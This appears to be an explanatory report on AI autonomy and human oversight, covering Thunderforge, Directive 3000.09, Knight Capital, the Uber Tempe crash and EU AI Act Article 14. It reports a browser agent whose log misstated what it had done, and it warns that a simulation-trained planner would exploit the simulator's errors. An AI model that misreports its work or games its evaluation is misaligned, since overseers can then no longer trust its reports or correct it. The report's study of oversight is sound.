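The Air Force also plans to buy more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that would fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Kendall said that ACE's results contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. Without a safety pilot, these aircraft must rely on onboard guards and fallback controllers, or on a remote operator whose radio link an enemy may jam. The X-62A flights, which had safety pilots, are good evidence that a learned policy can fly the manoeuvres but do little to show that it could fight without a pilot aboard.

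### What Thunderforge does

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. Scale AI leads the project, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners. The first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

Planning a large operation takes information on unit readiness, fuel and ammunition stocks, transport timetables, and the loads that bridges and ports can carry. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, this information sits in old, incompatible computer systems, and staff officers spend hundreds of hours putting it together. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked for software that summarises this information, drafts plans and orders, and runs automated wargames to compare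 courses of action.

IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes agents that examine a plan in parallel, across different areas of warfare, and point out weaknesses planners may have missed. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) also intends the system to query military databases and run the Defense Department's own simulations. The Indo-Pacific Command tried some of its functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, but the project was still in its early stages afterward. A useful next test would be to compare the weaknesses the agents find with those experienced officers find in the same plan.

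Dan Tadross of Scale AI says Thunderforge's design moves the human operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop". "On the loop" usually means that a system acts by itself and a person can stop it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But Tadross describes officers judging options that agents generate, which is at most level 4. Thunderforge therefore has less authority than his phrase suggests, and far less than the agent that flew the X-62A.

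Several things would have to change before Thunderforge's plans could take effect without staff. Its drafts are written for people to read, so someone would have to turn them into exact instructions and connect them to the units that carry them out. The databases would have to stay current without officers noticing that a port has closed or that a unit has overstated its readiness. The software would need reports confirming that each order had taken effect, and a rule for when to plan again. Commanders would also have to delegate their legal authority to give orders.

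The plans would also need a reliable check. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge for DIU, acknowledges that a language model may write a plan that looks convincing but sends a warship through Australia. A map and a few lines of code would catch that mistake. Goodman worries more about plans that seem thoughtful but whose reasoning is incoherent, and no simple program can check for that.

### Why a theatre plan is harder to hand over

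A theatre plan covers the forces in a whole region, often for months. Software can't learn to make such plans the way it learned to dogfight, because there are so few real cases. One training run for the Lockheed agent included tens of thousands of fights, none longer than five minutes. Major wars are often decades apart, and each has different weapons, allies and geography. Exercises help, but the officers who play the enemy can only guess how a real enemy would behave. Almost all the practice would have to come from simulated wargames, and software that compared thousands of plans in them would tend to pick one that benefits from errors in the simulation.

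An intelligent enemy will also look for the plan's weaknesses. Suppose a convoy can use a northern or a southern port. It gets through 90 per cent of the time if the enemy watches the other port, and 30 per cent if the enemy watches the one it uses. In the wargame, the simulated enemy watches the northern port 80 per cent of the time, so the planner always chooses the southern one and expects to succeed 78 per cent of the time. A real enemy who notices the pattern will watch the southern port, and the success rate will drop to 30 per cent. Choosing the port by coin toss for each convoy would give a success rate of 60 per cent whichever port the enemy watched.

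A dogfighting agent faces an adaptive opponent too, but that opponent has the same few controls, so the agent can prepare by fighting copies of itself. In a war, the enemy might attack somewhere else, bring in an ally or offer a ceasefire, and a wargame's designers can't list every such move.

The goal of a campaign is also much less clear than that of the dogfight. The dogfight had a formula for damage, but the team still had to keep revising the agent's rewards while a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of its fights. In a campaign, governments and commanders may disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, how far to go in defending an ally, or whether a quick victory is worth the danger of a wider war. An optimiser needs a weight for each of these considerations, and choosing the weights is a political decision.

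Finally, feedback on planning decisions is slow. A pilot sees the effect of a turn within seconds and can correct it, but a decision to move fuel to one port instead of another may matter only weeks later, when it is too late to reverse. Planners may never know whether the other port would have been better.

These difficulties affect some parts of a plan more than others. Finding a route for heavy vehicles that avoids weak bridges is an ordinary scheduling problem with a clear goal, and the result can be checked quickly. Military commands could hand such tasks to software long before they trusted it to decide where to fight.

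### The argument about speed

In 2023, Kendall argued for giving software more authority, saying, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He said that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while an AI needs a microsecond. The Lockheed agent acted every 20 milliseconds, so the microsecond is an exaggeration, but the agent was still faster than a pilot. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, two aircraft come about 530 feet closer in three tenths of a second and 35 feet closer in 20 milliseconds.

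Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a Pentagon targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command to build and provide autonomous systems across the US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying that the pace of war is changing faster than the process that supports it.

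Others in and around the military urge caution. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but says people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports his remarks and a dispute in which Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considers lawful. The targeting doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

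Kendall's argument is persuasive for dogfights and missile interception, where a person may be too slow to help, but much weaker for planning. Goodman wants faster planning because current methods can't keep up with modern warfare, but most of the delay he describes comes before anyone approves the plan. If officers spend 200 hours collecting and analysing data and 4 hours reviewing the result, automating all the collection and analysis would save 98 per cent of the time. Removing the review as well, the step most likely to catch an incoherent plan, would save only the other 2 per cent.

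### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early October, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

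The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person has to approve every shot. The directive also sets requirements for testing and control:

- Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.
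- The weapon must keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else break off the attack or ask an operator for further instructions.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, missions or expected countermeasures requires a new review if it takes the weapon outside what the officials approved. An armed aircraft whose software changed as quickly as the X-62A's might need repeated reviews. Some systems are exempt from senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships by intercepting attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

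In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of judgment is appropriate, and that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver is a serious weakness because commanders will be most tempted to use a weapon that isn't ready when the need is urgent.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so Thunderforge probably falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a broader definition that treats software as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under the present wording, an armed drone might need senior approval while the software that chose its target did not. The broader definition wouldn't cover a program that only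 drafts plans for officers to read, but it could cover Thunderforge if someone connected its orders directly to weapons.

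## Human supervision once the system acts

Like the commander of an autonomous weapon, someone who supervises a civilian control system no longer chooses each action, but still has to notice the rare wrong action and stop it in time.

### How many decisions a person can check

Google's cooling system chooses an action every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person who spent a minute on each decision would need 4.8 hours a day, so operators working in shifts could review them all. The controller on the TCV tokamak sends 10,000 sets of commands a second. Reviewing one second of its commands at the same rate would take a person about a week of continuous work.

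Even 288 decisions a day are hard to check well if nearly all of them are right. If one in 10,000 is wrong, an error occurs about once every 35 days. A reviewer who also objects to 1 per cent of the sound decisions will raise about 100 false alarms for every real error, and after a few weeks her colleagues may well stop listening to her.

Operators therefore have to approve policies and limits instead of individual actions. At the dam, the operator could approve one version of the policy, a maximum volume of 95 million cubic metres and a maximum speed for the gate. Software then checks every action against those limits. Each approval covers thousands of releases, so it deserves far more scrutiny than approval of a single release would, and she must approve the policy again whenever someone changes it. She also has to watch for conditions that the limits don't cover.

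### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gives the classic explanation of why monitoring an automatic system is hard. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks that they, the designers, can't work out how to automate. These usually include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

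Taking over from the system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. She also needs more skill than usual when she takes over, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

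The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time. Her general knowledge of the plant may also be poor, because people learn how a process behaves mostly by controlling it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would lack.

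Laboratory studies going back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

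The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, which also makes it hard for her to supervise. She can't check in real time whether it is following its rules, only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If she disagrees with one, it is unclear whose judgment should count. Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer under these conditions an impossible task.

Good control can also hide a fault. Suppose 4 million cubic metres flow into the reservoir each day, the controller releases the same amount, and a leak starts that grows by 0.1 million a day. The controller reduces the release to compensate, which keeps the water level steady for 40 days. By then the release is zero, so the controller can no longer compensate and the level starts to fall. An operator who watched only the water level would learn of the leak on day 41, but an alarm on unusual changes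 in the release could have warned her weeks earlier.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and says nobody should build the process if that response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Where people must take over, they could control the process by hand briefly in each shift or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they get the least practice.

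### Experiments with people who supervise AI agents

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews research on automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. Studies of simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes had all found this problem. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervision can become less effective as a system becomes more reliable.

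A related problem is automation bias, which means relying too much on what a system recommends or reports. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, using a language-model agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once and could change the agent's plan or try again. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the shopping basket, when the basket held only two.

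The team then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with this display than with the old one, by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary between people), but their accuracy hardly changed (a difference of 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that users' confidence is a poor way to judge a supervision display.

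Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant saw three kinds of result: correct code, code with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and code with a hidden fault that the checks missed. Participants readily recognised the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the hidden faults while remaining highly confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

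In earlier interviews by the same team, people said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the agent had been right before. One person became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Both studies used set tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on the subject either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. Real supervision is probably harder in one respect, because the supervisor of a live controller has to act before the harm is done, while many participants in the two studies were judging finished work.

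### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 2012, 45 minutes of unintended trading lost it more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

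The fault was in a program called SMARS, which divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, used to send these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

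In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

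When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this record never reached SMARS. SMARS made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion.

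Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening, in an account with a limit of $2 million. But nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders. The monitoring tool gave no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where a trade came from.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

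The SEC found that the loss could have been prevented by a second technician checking the installation, or by a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but not for SMARS. A better trading model would not have helped, because the failure did not involve a bad forecast of share prices.

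Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market after a weekend exercise and cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour with one operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's records and an inward-facing camera.

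| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Already looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second delay, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
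| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

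Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software didn't brake hard to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 miles an hour in the rest.

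The operator was therefore the main protection in an emergency. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

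The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the inward-facing cameras. The board found that the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests also contributed.

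The operator broke a clear rule rather than simply losing concentration, but Uber could have expected some operators to break it. Over the preceding year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy through occasional checks of the recordings. When the company resumed testing, it put two people in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and removed the delay before emergency braking.

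### What makes an override usable

Google's operators could exit AI control at any time, and Uber's operator could take over by touching the brake. Whether such an override protects anyone depends on what the supervisor can see, how much time she has to act, and what happens when she uses the override.

A supervisor needs to see what the system is about to do, alongside the limits it should stay within. Knight's monitoring tool showed trades that had already happened. At the dam, a useful display would show the planned release for the next few hours, the predicted volume and the reason for any unusual change.

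She also needs enough time, which designers can estimate:

time needed = time to notice and take over + time for the system to reach safety

About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. Stopping from 44 miles an hour took another 2.1 seconds. By those figures, the car would have had to alert her 5.1 seconds before impact for her to stop fully, only half a second after the radar first detected the pedestrian. One routine takeover is only a rough guide, and slowing down might have been enough. But if designers expect an emergency to leave only a second or two, they can't rely on a person as the main protection.

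Stopping must also lead to a safe state. A test car can usually brake to a halt, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and shutting a dam's gate during a flood would make matters worse. Disconnecting Knight's servers would have stopped new trades but left the firm with the shares it had already bought. Engineers have to decide in advance what each system's stop button does.

Finally, the supervisor must know how to take over and be free to do so. Supervisors keep the skill through practice. To feel free to act, they need a written rule, such as "disconnect the router if any account exceeds its limit, then look for the cause", and a manager who won't punish a false alarm. In an emergency, phoning for permission, as the Yokkaichi operators did, could use up the time available.

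### Who answers for a decision nobody approved

No one at Knight approved the 4 million trades, but the SEC charged the firm under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under that rule. The violation was the lack of adequate controls, so the SEC didn't need to trace each trade to a person's decision.

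The same rule requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate a few months earlier, relying on a report that eight senior employees had endorsed. By mistake, the certificate said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice. In its reviews, the firm had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Moving responsibility up to the people who approve the limits therefore helps only if they examine those limits properly.

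A fair division would follow what each party could have changed. The developer answers for faults in the design and for warning buyers of known weaknesses. The company that uses the system answers for its limits, its staffing and the decision to let it act. The supervisor answers for problems that she could have seen and stopped in the time available. In Tempe, this would leave the operator with part of the responsibility, since she had a clear view and enough time, and Uber with a large part too. (The NTSB investigates causes and doesn't assign legal liability.)

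To apply such a division, investigators need records of what the sensors measured, which software version was running, what limits applied and who had approved them. Without those records, the person nearest the controls may take the blame simply because her actions are easiest to reconstruct.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The people who oversee it must be able to:

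- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and migration uses are exempt.

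These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable covers the part of the Act containing Article 14.

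Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a fast controller can comply if people can monitor and stop it. But it sets no minimum time for a person to respond and no minimum share of errors they must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that responsibility for reducing automation bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make people's awareness of the bias possible, but much of the bias depends on workload, training and time pressure, which the deployer controls. Awareness may not be enough anyway, since the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident in their judgments while missing the hidden faults.

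### Can oversight become a formality?

Critics argue that a human supervisor can make a system look safe without making it safer. The workshop organisers in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) told participants that people use AI only where it is already very good, so its errors are hard to detect, and that the evidence shows overseers can't raise its accuracy. A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that Article 14 relies on a safeguard with no evidence that it works. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe an "illusion of accountability" when an agent lists its steps in a form that people can't really check.

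A nominal supervisor can increase the danger if designers remove other safeguards because of her presence. Uber's engineers made the car wait before emergency braking partly to give the operator a chance to take over. They could hardly have justified that delay without an operator.

Overseers can sometimes improve accuracy, though. The same people who missed hidden faults in the coding study found the visible ones, so engineers can make supervisors more effective by making faults visible. An alarm when SMARS bought more shares than a customer had ordered would have given Knight's staff a clear reason to disconnect it. People also have information that the software lacks. Participants in the browser studies often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result as the work went on, and an agent can't check its work against a requirement that nobody has given it.

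Companies can also measure how often their supervisors catch errors by adding artificial faults in a simulator. Bainbridge warns against adding them to the live system, because operators would stop trusting it. Suppose a dam operator catches 30 of 40 simulated faults, and the real controller makes one dangerous decision in 10,000. At 288 decisions a day, she would miss a dangerous one about every 139 days. She would probably miss them more often in real operation, since she expects faults during a drill. No dam owner could accept that rate, so most of the protection would have to come from automatic limits.
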